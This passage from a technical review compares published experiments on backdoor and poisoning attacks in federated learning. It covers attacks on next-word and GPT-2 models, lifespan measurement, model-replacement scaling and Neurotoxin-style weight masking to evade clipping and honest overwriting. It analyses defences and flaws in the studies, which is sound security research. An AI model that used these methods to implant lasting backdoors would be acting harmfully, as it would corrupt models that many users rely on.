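The attack also needs information that clients would usually lack under sampling. Mouri and colleagues assume that every client receives the shared model in every round, but in a phone system only the selected phones download it. A phone selected about once in 100 rounds would rarely see two consecutive models, so it could not estimate μ as described. It might instead use the difference between models many rounds apart, but that could produce a much larger update.

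Mouri and colleagues argue that malware could infect many phones without the effort of coordinating them. This makes a large attack easier to run, but 20% of a pool of a million is still 200,000 phones. That share is 2,000 times what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical for model poisoning.

### Why the results differ

How often an attacker takes part does not predict its success across these experiments. The percentages of rounds in the next table follow from the pool sizes, cohort sizes and shares of malicious clients.

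| Experiment | Aim | Clients | Cohort | Malicious share | Rounds with an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, larger share | Backdoor | 3,383 | 30 | 3.3% | 64% |
| Sun and colleagues, smaller share | Backdoor | 3,383 | 30 | 0.33% | 9% |
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, Reddit | Backdoor | 83,293 | 100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, FEMNIST, data poisoning | Untargeted | 34,000 | 50 | 0.1% | 5% |
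| Shejwalkar and colleagues, FEMNIST, model poisoning | Untargeted | 34,000 | 50 | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Dao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Backdoor | 100 | 10 | 10% | 67% |
| Dao and colleagues, FEMNIST | Backdoor | 3,550 | 30 | 10% | 96% |
| Chen and colleagues | Backdoor | 100 | 10 | 1% to 10% | 10% to 67% |
| Mouri and colleagues, cross-device | Untargeted | 50,000 | 500 | 20% | Practically all |

The Reddit attacker was present in about 1% of rounds, and its backdoor averaged 50% accuracy. The split trigger on FEMNIST reached 0.2% backdoor accuracy, although an attacker was present in 96% of rounds.

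The attacker's aim explains part of the difference. An untargeted attacker works against every honest client, because all of them train the model to be accurate. Honest clients may do little to counteract a backdoor if they rarely have similar data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave only the attacker images with the backdoor feature, and they note that a backdoor fades faster when honest clients have similar images. In tests with 10 to 50 targeted writers, Sun and colleagues found that a backdoor was harder to implant when it covered more people's handwriting.

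Attacks late in training have an advantage. In the word-prediction tests of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, backdoors from the first rounds disappeared quickly because honest updates were large and pointed in similar directions. Backdoors from later rounds tended to stay because honest updates by then mostly cancelled each other out. Dao and colleagues started every attack at this later stage. When an attacker's clients are drawn at random throughout training, many of the draws come too early to have this advantage, although the attacker can benefit if the operator keeps training the model after release.

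Measuring peak rather than average success can reverse a result. Dao and colleagues tested a rule that reverses the update to a weight when too few clients agree on its direction. With the fixed pattern on CIFAR-10, backdoor accuracy under this rule peaked at 100% but averaged only 11.3% over the last 30 rounds of the attack. By the one-round standard of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the attack succeeded completely. Reporting the peak makes a backdoor look more dangerous because it is the backdoor's highest accuracy, but it makes an untargeted attack look less dangerous because it is the model's highest accuracy.

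Clipping most hinders attackers that are rarely drawn. In Dao and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, clipping cut backdoor accuracy from 99.4% to zero when malicious clients took part in only one round and scaled up their updates. It reduced accuracy only from 58.2% to 48.9% when they attacked throughout the 300 rounds with updates of ordinary size. An attacker that controls 0.01% of a large client pool needs large updates to make up for the rounds it misses, and clipping shrinks those updates.

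None of these experiments tests clipping over a full training run against a backdoor attacker who controls 0.1% or less of the clients. The closest is the test by Sun and colleagues, in which the attacker controlled 0.33% of the clients, clients were drawn at random, and updates were clipped to a maximum length of 10. That limit was far above the length of most honest updates, yet the attack was much weaker than when the attacker controlled 3.3% of the clients.

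## Experiments on how fast a backdoor fades

An attacker who misses most rounds needs the backdoor to last through the rounds they miss. To measure how long it lasts, researchers let the attacker take part in one round or a longer attack window, then remove the attacker and continue training with only honest clients. They keep testing the model on the attacker's chosen inputs to track backdoor accuracy.

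### How to measure a lifespan

Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, reduced this record to one number, the lifespan. Let $a_t$ be the backdoor accuracy t rounds after the attack ends, and κ a threshold, usually 50%. The lifespan is then

$$L = \max\{t : a_t > \kappa\}$$

Zhang and colleagues' formula defines a backdoor's lifespan as the last round in which its accuracy is above the threshold, but their text describes it as the first round in which accuracy drops below the threshold. *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for federated learning without a central server, also counts the rounds until the drop. The two definitions agree if accuracy falls steadily, but not if it dips below the threshold and recovers. If a backdoor's accuracy falls below a 50% threshold in round 3, recovers in round 10 and stays below it after round 60, its lifespan is 60 by the formula and about 3 by the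 description.

The measured lifespan also depends on the threshold. In one word-prediction test by Zhang and colleagues, an ordinary backdoor's accuracy fell below 50% after 11 rounds but reached zero only after 24, so an attacker who needs the backdoor to work only occasionally has up to twice as long. The threshold must exceed the accuracy a clean model would reach by chance, which is about 50% on tasks with two possible answers. For these tasks, Zhang and colleagues give a threshold of 75% in their text and 60% in their tables. *STAIN-FL* uses 25% in one of its summaries and reports that persistence depends non-linearly on the threshold, so nobody can convert a lifespan from one threshold to another.

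The length of the attack window matters even more. Zhang and colleagues trained a next-word model on Reddit posts with 8,000 clients, ten per round. One malicious client took part in every round of the window, and the server clipped all updates. The attacker wanted the model to complete certain sentence openings with an insult. The table gives the backdoor's lifespans in rounds for an ordinary attack.

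| Attack window | "People in [place] are" | "[Skin colour] people are" | "Roads in [place] are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 rounds | 11 | 17 | 18 |
| 60 rounds | 18 | 25 | 63 |
| 80 rounds | 44 | 78 | 124 |
| 100 rounds | 55 | 108 | 159 |

Forty rounds was the shortest window in which the attack reached 100% backdoor accuracy on all three sets of sentences. The extra rounds could not raise accuracy further, but they made the backdoor last five to nine times as long. In the earlier example with a single weight, this is like pushing w far beyond the threshold of 0.5, which doesn't make the backdoor work better but means honest training takes longer to undo it.

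Zhang and colleagues compare their attacker with one who controls few devices, because 40 malicious updates are only about 0.2% of the 22,000 updates in such a training run. But their attacker sends its updates in consecutive rounds. If the server drew 40 malicious updates at random over 2,200 rounds, they would be 55 rounds apart on average, longer than all three lifespans in the first row.

Even short gaps between the attacker's rounds weaken the attack. The backdoor for the skin-colour sentences had a lifespan of 11 rounds when the attacker took part in every second round of an 80-round window, and 17 rounds when it took part in 40 rounds in a row. The number of malicious updates appears to be the same in both cases.

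These lifespans may be overestimates. Dao and colleagues found that the Neurotoxin experiments tested the backdoor on the same data the attacker had used to train it, and a model can remember those examples without responding to new ones. The malicious clients also shared one dataset, which Dao and colleagues say strongly affects how long a backdoor lasts.

### Replacing the model in one round

If the server might sample an attacker's clients only once, the attacker cannot count on having 40 rounds to build up a backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues designed model replacement for this situation. Starting from the current shared model $w_t$, the attacker trains a backdoored model w\*. It then chooses its update so that the server's averaging step turns the shared model into w\*.

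Suppose the attacker is client 1 in a cohort of n clients with equal amounts of data. The server computes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{n}\left(\Delta_1 + \sum_{k=2}^{n}\Delta_k\right)$$

Setting the result equal to w\* and solving for the attacker's update gives

$$\Delta_1 = \frac{n}{\eta}(w^* - w_t) - \sum_{k=2}^{n}\Delta_k$$

The attacker can't see the honest updates, so it leaves out the sum and sends only the first part. The averaging divides this by n and multiplies it by η, which exactly cancels the scaling, and the new model is

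$$w_{t+1} = w^* + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{k=2}^{n}\Delta_k$$

The model therefore ends up at w\* plus roughly one round of honest training. Early in training, that round may move it far enough to destroy the backdoor. Near convergence, honest updates mostly reflect quirks of each client's data and largely cancel out, so the model stays close to w\*.

When clients have different amounts of data, Sun and colleagues give the scaling factor as the cohort's total number of examples divided by the product of η and the attacker's own number of examples. An attacker who doesn't know these values can raise the factor from round to round and watch backdoor accuracy, but must be sampled several times to do this. The attacker could also guess the factor. In tests by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, factors below the exact value still gave high backdoor accuracy, and factors above it did not ruin the model.

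Norm clipping limits model replacement because the scaled update is n/η times as long as the change the attacker wants. If the server caps updates at length τ, one attacker can move the model by at most ητ/n per round. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, with 30 clients per round and η = 1, caps of 3, 5 and 10 limited the attacker to moving the model by 0.1, 0.17 and 0.33 per round, respectively. With 300 clients per round, a cap of 3 would lower the limit to 0.01.

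How much clipping weakens the attack also depends on the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed a scaled update of length 53.3 to make the Reddit model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Replacing "is" with the much rarer word "tastes" halved the length to 26.7. A cap of 15, which they used in a separate test, would have cut the first update to 28% of its length and the second to 56%. Backdoor sentences with rare openings and common endings are therefore the easiest to implant under clipping.

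### After a single malicious round

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement by including one malicious client in a single round and tracking the model for 95 more rounds. There was no clipping, and the attacker multiplied its update by 100. Backdoor accuracy immediately rose to almost 100% and then gradually declined, while ordinary accuracy stayed the same. Data poisoning without scaling failed to implant a backdoor in a single round.

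In the word-prediction model, backdoors with a common opening such as "like driving", or with an uncommon ending such as "Jeep", faded fastest. Even these remained effective for more than 20 rounds. The attacker could also implant ten sentences at once with one scaled update, all with at least 90% backdoor accuracy immediately afterwards.

In the image model, backdoor accuracy dropped soon after the attack and then rose again without any help from the attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's low learning rate, meaning that it trained in small steps. This produces a backdoored model very close to the shared one, and most other models nearby lack the backdoor. Honest clients take larger steps, which move the model out of the small region where the backdoor works. But the attack has also shifted the model in the backdoor's direction, so honest training is likely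 to settle on a model that contains it again. A higher learning rate would avoid the dip but make the malicious update stand out more.

The image results come from a narrow test. The attacker wanted the model to classify cars with a certain feature, such as green paint, as birds. For each feature, the test used 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of only three photographs. The server also applied only a tenth of each round's average update (η = 0.1), so honest training corrected the model slowly. With n = 10, this gives the scaling factor of 100.

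### What makes honest training erase a backdoor

Honest clients erase a backdoor unintentionally when training on their own data changes the weights it depends on. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses one skill when it trains only on others.

How often this happens depends partly on how common the trigger is in honest data. Zhang and colleagues shortened the opening that activates their backdoor from three words to two and then to one. The backdoor's lifespan after an 80-round attack fell from 78 rounds to 54 and then to 32. A single common word appears in many honest clients' text, so their updates keep changing the weights attached to it. Similarly, in the car experiments, a striped wall in the background made a more durable trigger than green paint, probably because green cars look more like the cars in honest clients' photographs.

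Correct labels have a stronger effect, because they train the model directly against the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues relabelled images from one ordinary class as another, while honest clients kept correctly labelled images of the same class. The backdoor lasted 116 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 943 on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images but spreads them over 100 classes instead of ten, so each honest client had far fewer images that could correct the mistake. When the attacker instead used pictures of one airline's planes, honest clients had almost no similar images, and the CIFAR-100 backdoor faded too slowly to measure its lifespan.

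Zhang and colleagues conclude that backdoors are also harder to erase from larger models. After the attack ended, backdoor accuracy stayed much higher in GPT-2, a language model with 120 million weights, than in the smaller network they used for most tests. But the attack on GPT-2 began in round 0 and the attack on the smaller network began in round 2,000, so model size may not be the only reason for the difference.

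Random noise added by the server shortens a backdoor's lifespan a little. An amount too small to give a useful privacy guarantee cut an ordinary backdoor's lifespan from 17 rounds to 13.

### Early and late attacks

A backdoor should last longer if it is implanted late, because honest updates increasingly cancel each other out as training goes on. To test this, Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained the word-prediction model for 10,000 rounds and used single-round attacks to implant the same sentence at different points. Backdoors implanted in very early rounds faded quickly, while those implanted after round 1,000 tended to last.

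An attacker sampled in a random round of that training run would have a 90% chance of being in the favourable period. In a shorter run of 2,000 rounds, the chance would be 50% if the period still began at round 1,000. Gboard's training runs lasted 530 to 3,600 rounds, but its cohorts are much larger, so the period may begin earlier.

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) tested the timing of a different kind of attack, which used no trigger. Malicious clients relabelled every image of one class as another, for example dogs as cats, and otherwise ran the official software. Honest clients had correctly labelled images of the same class. The simulation had 50 clients, five of them malicious, and trained on five clients per round for 200 rounds. Tolpegin and colleagues measured recall, the share of images in the attacked class that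 the model still classified correctly.

When the malicious clients took part only before round 75, recall fell but recovered quickly once they left. The final models performed about as well as unattacked models, although a few took 50 to 100 rounds longer to reach that level. When the attack began at round 75, recall fluctuated sharply. It returned to normal as soon as a round included fewer malicious clients, even if the previous round had included many.

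The damage to the finished model therefore depended largely on the last few rounds. Tolpegin and colleagues compared training runs whose final cohort included a malicious client with runs whose final cohort did not:

| Attacked class and false label | Recall, attacker in last round | Recall, no attacker in last round |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane as bird | 73.9% | 82.5% |
| Car as truck | 77.3% | 89.4% |
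| Dog as cat | 57.5% | 73.1% |
| Trousers as dress | 84.3% | 96.3% |
| Coat as shirt | 51.5% | 89.6% |
| Shirt as T-shirt | 49.8% | 73.2% |

If five of 50 clients are malicious, the chance that the final cohort includes at least one of them is 42%. In the worked example of a large phone system, the chance is about 3%. Sampling therefore protects strongly against attacks that honest clients reverse within a round or two.

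Tolpegin and colleagues also simulated malicious clients that make themselves available more often than honest ones, for instance by staying on a charger. From round 75 on, each place in the cohort had a 60% to 90% chance of going to a malicious client. Recall then fell by more than 20 percentage points if at least 10% of the clients were malicious. Below that share, greater availability made little difference because there were too few malicious clients to fill the places.

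Attacks late in training worked better in both studies, but for different reasons. In the study by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, late honest updates hardly changed how the model handled the rare sentence, so the backdoor lasted. In the other study, honest clients kept training the model on correctly labelled dog images, so the mislabelling attack faded quickly at any stage. A late start helped there only because training ended before honest clients could fully undo the attack's effect.

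### Training settings that speed up erosion

The operator chooses how honest clients train, and so can influence how fast they erase a backdoor. In *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, Lachnit and Karame (2025) noticed that some published attacks last longer partly because of these choices. In the original experiments with A3FL, the attack that optimises its trigger pattern, the honest clients' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame kept the rate constant at 0.02, the backdoor's lifespan fell by up to 79%, and accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by up to 9.7%.

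Lachnit and Karame then varied five settings in an image task on CIFAR-10. The simulation had 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and the server sampled ten clients per round. After 1,000 clean rounds, the malicious clients attacked for 200 rounds, and training continued for another 4,000 without them. They tested A3FL and three other attacks, Chameleon, DarkFed and FCBA. For each honest setting, they also varied the attacker's setting and recorded the longest backdoor lifespan the attacker could achieve.

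| Honest clients' setting | Change | Reduction in longest lifespan | Cost in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate (step size) | 0.05 to 0.5 | 87% to 100% | little up to a rate of 0.2 |
| Passes over the local data per round | 2 to 20 | more than 91% | under 3 points; up to 6.3 with FCBA |
| Batch size (examples per step) | 128 to 32 | more than 70% | under 1 point; none with FCBA |
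| Weight decay (shrinks all weights at each step) | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 62% to 100% | up to 2.4 points; 6.2 with FCBA |
| Momentum (carries over earlier steps) | 0.8 to 0.99 | 47% to 85% | up to 24.8 points |

Most of these changes make honest clients move the model further in each round, by taking larger steps or more of them. Small batches and weight decay also make a model less likely to memorise individual examples. In a statistical analysis of all the results, batch size and weight decay affected how long a backdoor lasted but had no significant effect on its accuracy during the attack. Momentum had no significant effect on either. The five settings together accounted for only about 17% of the variation in lifespan, so lifespan also depended heavily on the attack and on the attacker's own settings.

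Lachnit and Karame recommend a learning rate of 0.15 that falls by 0.1% per round, ten passes over the local data, batches of 32, weight decay of 0.0005 and momentum of 0.9. They tested this combination against attackers who adjusted their settings in response. Without any other defence, it cut the lifespan of A3FL from 1,000 rounds to about 14 and lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.9 points. The original lifespan may have been longer, since this test ended 1,000 rounds after the attack. Chameleon's lifespan fell from 312 rounds to zero and FCBA's from 237 to zero.

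The settings did not stop A3FL from planting a backdoor. While the attack lasted, backdoor accuracy was still about 85%, compared with 96% under the original settings. The benefit comes after the attacker leaves, so it is especially relevant to sampling, which determines when the attacker returns. In the worked case, the attacker has about a 34% chance of returning within 14 rounds and is practically certain to return within 1,000.

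The recommendation may be demanding for phones. Lachnit and Karame say it adds no computational overhead, because the model reached 80% accuracy after 164 rounds instead of 247. But each selected client made ten passes over its data per round instead of two. That is 1,640 passes instead of 494, or more than three times as much computation. A longer session would also give a phone more time to drop out before it finishes.

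The tests combined the settings with Krum, Multi-Krum, FoolsGold and a related rule called Bulyan, but not with norm clipping. Clipping shortens long honest updates as well as malicious ones, so it could cancel part of the gain from larger steps. All the tasks were image classification, and better settings for a keyboard model may be different.

### Small pools, fixed data and no return

Lachnit and Karame also surveyed how participation is modeled in 15 papers on backdoor attacks. In eight, a fixed group of between 1% and 30% of the clients is malicious. The other seven put an attacker into training on a schedule, ranging from every round to every tenth round. Six never remove the attacker, so they cannot measure the backdoor's lifespan. In the image experiments for which the survey gives client numbers, the largest pool had 1,000 clients and the next largest 200. Four papers had every client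 train in every round.

In a simulation with a small client pool, a backdoor can last far too long or fade far too soon, because the pool cannot represent rare honest data. Suppose one phone in 10,000 has the attacker's chosen phrase with its normal ending. In the worked case, such a phone would take part in about 3% of rounds, as often as the attacker does. In a simulation with 100 clients and ten per round, either no honest client has the phrase and nothing corrects the backdoor, or at least one has it and takes part in one round in ten on average.

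Researchers also keep the honest data fixed in these experiments, dividing a dataset among the clients before training and reusing it throughout. In the tests with 4,000 clean rounds, each client would have trained on the same images about 400 times after the attack. In real use, the data change as phone users write about new events and use different words in different seasons. These changes could make honest updates larger again late in training and erode the backdoor faster, or they could leave a trigger phrase unused for months.

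The measured lifespans also don't apply to an attacker who sends a single clipped update and then waits. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a single round but no clipping, and Zhang and colleagues used clipping but at least 40 malicious updates. Dao and colleagues combined a single malicious round with clipping on CIFAR-10, but backdoor accuracy was zero, so there was no lifespan to measure.

Finally, the attacker never comes back in these experiments, so a lifespan measures the time until backdoor accuracy falls below a threshold, but not how much work the attacker must repeat when the server next samples one of the attacker's clients. Low backdoor accuracy also doesn't prove that honest training has undone the attack. In the image model of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, backdoor accuracy fell and then recovered by itself.

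## Experiments with backdoors built to resist overwriting

Honest clients erase an ordinary backdoor because their training happens to change the weights it depends on. Since 2022, researchers have designed attacks to avoid this, for example by placing the backdoor in weights that honest training rarely changes. If a backdoor lasted hundreds of rounds, the rounds in which the attacker isn't sampled would matter much less. But most experiments with these attacks let the attacker implant the backdoor under far easier conditions than random sampling would allow.

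### Using the weights that honest clients leave alone

In a typical round, a small share of the weights accounts for most of the length of the averaged honest update, and many other weights barely move. Neurotoxin, the attack that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2022, relies on this pattern, since a backdoor that depends only on the weights that barely move should last longer.

The attacker can't see the honest updates of coming rounds, so it uses the last global update as an estimate. It ranks the weights by how much that update changed them. It then trains on its poisoned data as usual, but cancels any change to the highest-ranked weights at every step. If S is the set of those weights and $p_i$ is the change that the attacker's training proposes for weight i, the change it actually makes is

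$$\tilde p_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } i \in S \\ p_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A two-weight example shows why this could matter under sampling. Suppose a backdoor could use either a busy weight or a quiet one, and honest training shrinks the attacker's change by 10% per round in the busy weight and 1% in the quiet one. The change halves in about seven rounds in the busy weight and 69 in the quiet one. In the worked example of a large phone system (cohorts of 300 from a pool of 10 million, 0.01% of them compromised), the attacker waits 34 rounds on average between appearances. After 34 rounds, 3% of the change to the busy weight would remain, compared with 71% of the change to the quiet one.

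The restriction leaves the attacker fewer weights to work with, so the backdoor needs more rounds to reach full accuracy. Avoiding the most heavily updated 1% to 5% of the weights lengthened the backdoor's lifespan in all of the next-word tests with an 80-round attack window. Avoiding 45% shortened it to between 1 and 16 rounds, compared with 44 to 124 rounds for an ordinary backdoor.

### How much longer the backdoor lasts

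Zhang and colleagues ran most of their tests on the next-word model described earlier, with one of the ten clients malicious in every round of the attack window. After a 40-round window, Neurotoxin's backdoor for sentences about people in certain places stayed above 50% accuracy for 67 rounds, compared with 11 for an ordinary backdoor. It took more than 170 rounds to disappear, compared with 24 for the ordinary one.

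The next table gives Neurotoxin's lifespans for the same three sets of sentences as before, with the ratio to the ordinary attack in brackets.

| Attack window | Sentences about people in a place | Sentences about skin colour | Sentences about roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 rounds | 67 (6.1) | 70 (4.1) | 54 (3.0) |
| 60 rounds | 110 (6.1) | 105 (4.2) | 147 (2.3) |
| 80 rounds | 197 (4.5) | 123 (1.6) | 235 (1.9) |
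| 100 rounds | 235 (4.3) | 173 (1.6) | 173 (1.1) |

Neurotoxin helps most when ordinary backdoors fade quickly. With a single common word as the trigger, it extended the backdoor's lifespan from 32 rounds to 122. Honest clients rarely write about the roads in a particular country, so an ordinary backdoor for those sentences already lasted 159 rounds after the longest window, and Neurotoxin added only 14.

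Zhang and colleagues also tested cohorts of 100, which dilute each malicious update ten times as much. They lengthened the attack window to 150 rounds, again with one malicious client per round. The backdoor's lifespan was 154 rounds with Neurotoxin and 56 with the ordinary attack. The attacker sent 150 of the 300,000 updates in the training run, or one in 2,000. If the server had drawn malicious clients 150 times by random sampling, their updates would have arrived about 20 rounds apart on average.

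A little random noise added by the server shortened Neurotoxin's lifespan from 70 rounds to 41, but an ordinary backdoor's only from 17 to 13. Zhang and colleagues suggest that honest updates already disturb the weights an ordinary backdoor uses, so extra noise makes less difference. Neurotoxin uses weights that honest updates barely change, but noise affects all weights equally. Training with differential privacy adds more noise than this test did, so it may leave the attacker fewer weights that stay nearly unchanged.

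Another defence applies only the largest changes in each round's average and discards the rest. It weakened Neurotoxin but did not eliminate it, even though it seems almost designed to stop this attack. Presumably, the malicious client can change a weight so much that its average change becomes one of the largest, even if other clients barely change it.

### Curvature as an explanation

Zhang and colleagues offer a second explanation for Neurotoxin's durability, based on the shape of the attacker's loss function L, which measures the model's error on poisoned examples. When a backdoor works well, the weights w are close to a minimum of L. If later training shifts them by a small vector δ, the loss becomes approximately

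$$L(w+\delta) \approx L(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If the loss curves only slightly, honest training can move the model a long way before the backdoor fails. The largest eigenvalue of H is the largest curvature in any direction. The trace, the sum of all eigenvalues, is proportional to the average curvature.

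Zhang and colleagues measured both after implanting backdoors in two models, one for CIFAR-10 images and one for the sentiment of tweets:

| Task | Attack | Largest eigenvalue | Trace | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 899 | 2,331 | 116 |
| CIFAR-10 | Neurotoxin | 210 | 668 | 405 |
| Tweets | Ordinary | 0.004 | 0.097 | 278 |
| Tweets | Neurotoxin | 0.002 | 0.027 | 416 |

In both cases Neurotoxin left the model at a flatter point and the backdoor lasted longer. The trace fell by a factor of about 3.5 in both models, but the lifespan grew by a factor of 3.5 in one and only 1.5 in the other. The CIFAR-10 lifespan is also uncertain, since Zhang and colleagues give 279 rounds for Neurotoxin elsewhere.

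These measurements don't directly test the reasoning behind the attack. Neurotoxin is supposed to work because honest updates go in some directions and not others, but the trace counts all directions equally. A more direct test would measure the curvature along the honest updates, or how much of each honest update falls on the weights the backdoor uses.

### Four other designs

In *Chameleon*, Dai and Li (2023) studied which honest clients' images erase a backdoor. If the attacker wants the model to classify cars in front of a striped wall as birds, images of other cars weaken the backdoor because they look similar but have a different label. Bird images help preserve it, because training on them reinforces the label the attacker wants. When Dai and Li removed the other cars from honest clients' data, the backdoor lasted much longer, and when they removed the birds, it faded sooner. Their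 attack, also called Chameleon, first trains the model's internal features so that the striped-wall cars resemble birds more and other cars less. It then freezes those features and trains only the part of the model that assigns labels. After a 230-round window, the backdoor lasted 1,106 rounds, compared with 283 for the best of three competing attacks. For cars with racing stripes, which vary more in appearance, it lasted 264 rounds, compared with 70.

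The Full Combination Backdoor Attack (FCBA) trains the model on many incomplete versions of one trigger. In *Beyond Traditional Threats*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) divided a small pattern into four blocks and gave each malicious client a different combination of one, two or three of them. A trigger with m blocks has 2^m − 2 incomplete combinations, so four blocks required 14 malicious clients. Each sent a single update, scaled up to survive averaging. After 120 clean rounds, backdoor accuracy with the complete pattern was 99.5% on handwritten digits, 79.5% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on traffic signs. The older split-trigger attack, with four clients and one block each, reached 64.6%, 70.7% and 1.0%. The combinations do not explain the whole difference, because the older attack also lasted longer when Liu and colleagues spread it over 14 rounds instead of four.

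In *SDBA*, Choe, Park and colleagues (2025) tested a language model's layers one at a time and placed the backdoor in those where it took hold best. In a small recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, they needed both the weights that process the current word and those that carry context from earlier words. Avoiding unstable weights, as Neurotoxin does, helped in the first group but made the backdoor fade sooner in the second. In the larger GPT-2 model, a single type of layer was enough, and avoiding unstable weights did not help. With norm clipping, the backdoor in the recurrent network lasted 107 rounds after a 100-round window, compared with 61 for Neurotoxin. In GPT-2 it lasted 561 rounds after a 30-round window, compared with 423 for Neurotoxin.

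*Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes EDBA, which is meant to separate the backdoor from the model's main task. The attacker repeatedly adjusts the trigger so that adding it to an image changes the model's output as much as possible. The attacker then trains the model to give the chosen label to images with the trigger, with a penalty that keeps the malicious update small. The durability test used CIFAR-10 and 200 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The server ran FLAME, a defence that filters out unusual updates, clips the rest and adds noise. Malicious clients took part during the first 400 rounds, and the backdoor then stayed effective for more than 1,000 rounds without them, while the accuracy of Neurotoxin's backdoor gradually declined.

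EDBA's lasting effect may come partly from the trigger itself, since an optimised trigger can fool even a clean model, as IBA's did. Researchers would need to test EDBA's trigger on a clean model to determine how much of the effect came from malicious updates.

SDBA's lifespans need a different caution because Choe and colleagues define lifespan in two ways. Their formula counts rounds from the start of the attack, but their text counts from the end. The published numbers fit the text. In one test, for example, an ordinary backdoor had a lifespan of 36 rounds even at a threshold of 3%, although the attack lasted 100 rounds.

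### A backdoor that lingers at a low level

In *STAIN-FL*, presented in August 2026, four organisations jointly train a model to detect incidents such as robberies and accidents in surveillance videos. One of them labels its low-light videos of incidents as normal and, like Neurotoxin, changes only the weights that honest training changes least. It attacks either in every round of a set window or in only some of those rounds, and the paper calls the second kind a sparse attack. In one sparse attack, which gave the paper's longest persistence figure, backdoor accuracy had still not settled below 20% when the experiment ended, 919 rounds after the attack.

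*STAIN-FL* counts the rounds until backdoor accuracy falls below a threshold and stays there. Read literally, this is almost the same as lifespan under Zhang and colleagues' formula. It differs from the time to the first drop because a single late recovery can extend the count by hundreds of rounds. The threshold matters more here. At the usual 50%, the same backdoor's accuracy fell below the threshold and stayed there within 20 rounds, the shortest time the measure can record.

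The count also seems to rely on smoothed accuracy. *STAIN-FL* reports that backdoor accuracy for this attack settled below 25% after 250 rounds, yet was at or above 25% in 382 rounds after the attack. Both figures can be true only if the first ignores some brief recoveries. The paper's headline figure, that sparse attacks stayed above 25% for an average of 336 rounds, is also a total count of rounds rather than the length of an unbroken stretch. On average, sparse attacks settled below 25% after 120 rounds.

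A low threshold is especially hard to interpret in this task because the model has only two possible outputs. Even without an attack, a model would classify some incidents as normal, particularly in dark footage, so part of the remaining 20% may be ordinary error.

The 919-round result also does not show that sparse attacks last longer, because a continuous attack that changed the same share of weights did not settle below 20% either. *STAIN-FL* tested four other shares with plain averaging, and at three of them the continuous attack took longer to settle than the sparse one. The experiment had no client sampling, so all four organisations trained in every round. The malicious one held 38% of the training data.

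### How the attacks do in each other's tests

Papers introducing later attacks usually compare them with Neurotoxin, and so also test its claims. The results on images are mixed. Dai and Li trained a model on CIFAR-100 and targeted bicycles against a black background. Neurotoxin's backdoor lasted 112 rounds and an ordinary one lasted 133. In another test, with a 40% threshold, they lasted 221 and 215 rounds respectively, and in a deeper network only 7 and 13. With two other kinds of trigger, however, Neurotoxin's backdoor lasted about one and a half times as long as the ordinary one.

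In Choe and colleagues' experiments with a small recurrent network, Neurotoxin's backdoor took 118 rounds to fall below 3% accuracy, compared with 36 for the ordinary attack. In GPT-2, the lifespans were much closer, at 391 and 355 rounds with a 50% threshold. Zhang and colleagues also found that Neurotoxin had little advantage in GPT-2, because ordinary backdoors already lasted so long there. The size and type of model can therefore affect how long a backdoor lasts more than the method of attack does.

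How the data are divided among clients can matter as much. Dai and Li repeated the bicycle test with three splits of the data. In the most even split, Chameleon lasted 661 rounds and Neurotoxin 112. In the middle split, they lasted 261 and 230 rounds, so Chameleon's advantage nearly disappeared. In the most uneven split, they lasted 393 and 214 rounds.

Defences also shortened Chameleon's lifespan. Dai and Li used norm clipping throughout. Adding Krum cut the bicycle backdoor's lifespan from 661 rounds to 72, and adding FLAME cut it to 102. The backdoor still lasted longer than those of the competing attacks, but its lifespan was much closer to the gaps it would have to survive between an attacker's selections in a phone system.

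The EDBA paper reports that norm clipping cut Neurotoxin's backdoor accuracy from 95% to 10%, which is surprising because Zhang and colleagues had used clipping in all their tests. Different clipping limits or training settings might explain the drop. But the ordinary attack in the EDBA paper reached only 9% without a defence, about what guessing would achieve with ten classes, while Dao and colleagues reached 58% with an ordinary fixed pattern on the same dataset. The EDBA comparison may therefore understate how well the competing attacks work.

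Researchers who propose an attack have a reason to tune it more carefully than the attacks they compare it with. This could partly explain why each new attack beats its predecessors by a wide margin. Neurotoxin's advantage on small text models is better supported, because Choe and colleagues also found it in a paper that proposed a different attack.

### An attacker in nearly every round

Almost all of these lifespans follow a long attack window in which the attacker took part in every round. The next table shows the conditions. "Rounds above 50%" is the lifespan, except for FCBA, which was last measured after 120 rounds, and STAIN-FL, for which it is the settling time.

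| Attack and task | Pool | Cohort | Attack window | Malicious share | Rounds above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin, next word | 8,000 | 10 | 40 rounds, attacker in each | 1 of 10 in the cohort | 54 to 70 |
| Neurotoxin, next word | 8,000 | 10 | 80 rounds, attacker in every second | 1 of 10 in the cohort | 51 |
| Neurotoxin, next word | 8,000 | 100 | 150 rounds, attacker in each | 1 of 100 in the cohort | 154 |
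| Chameleon, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10 | 230 rounds, attacker in each | 1 of 10 in the cohort | 264 and 1,106 |
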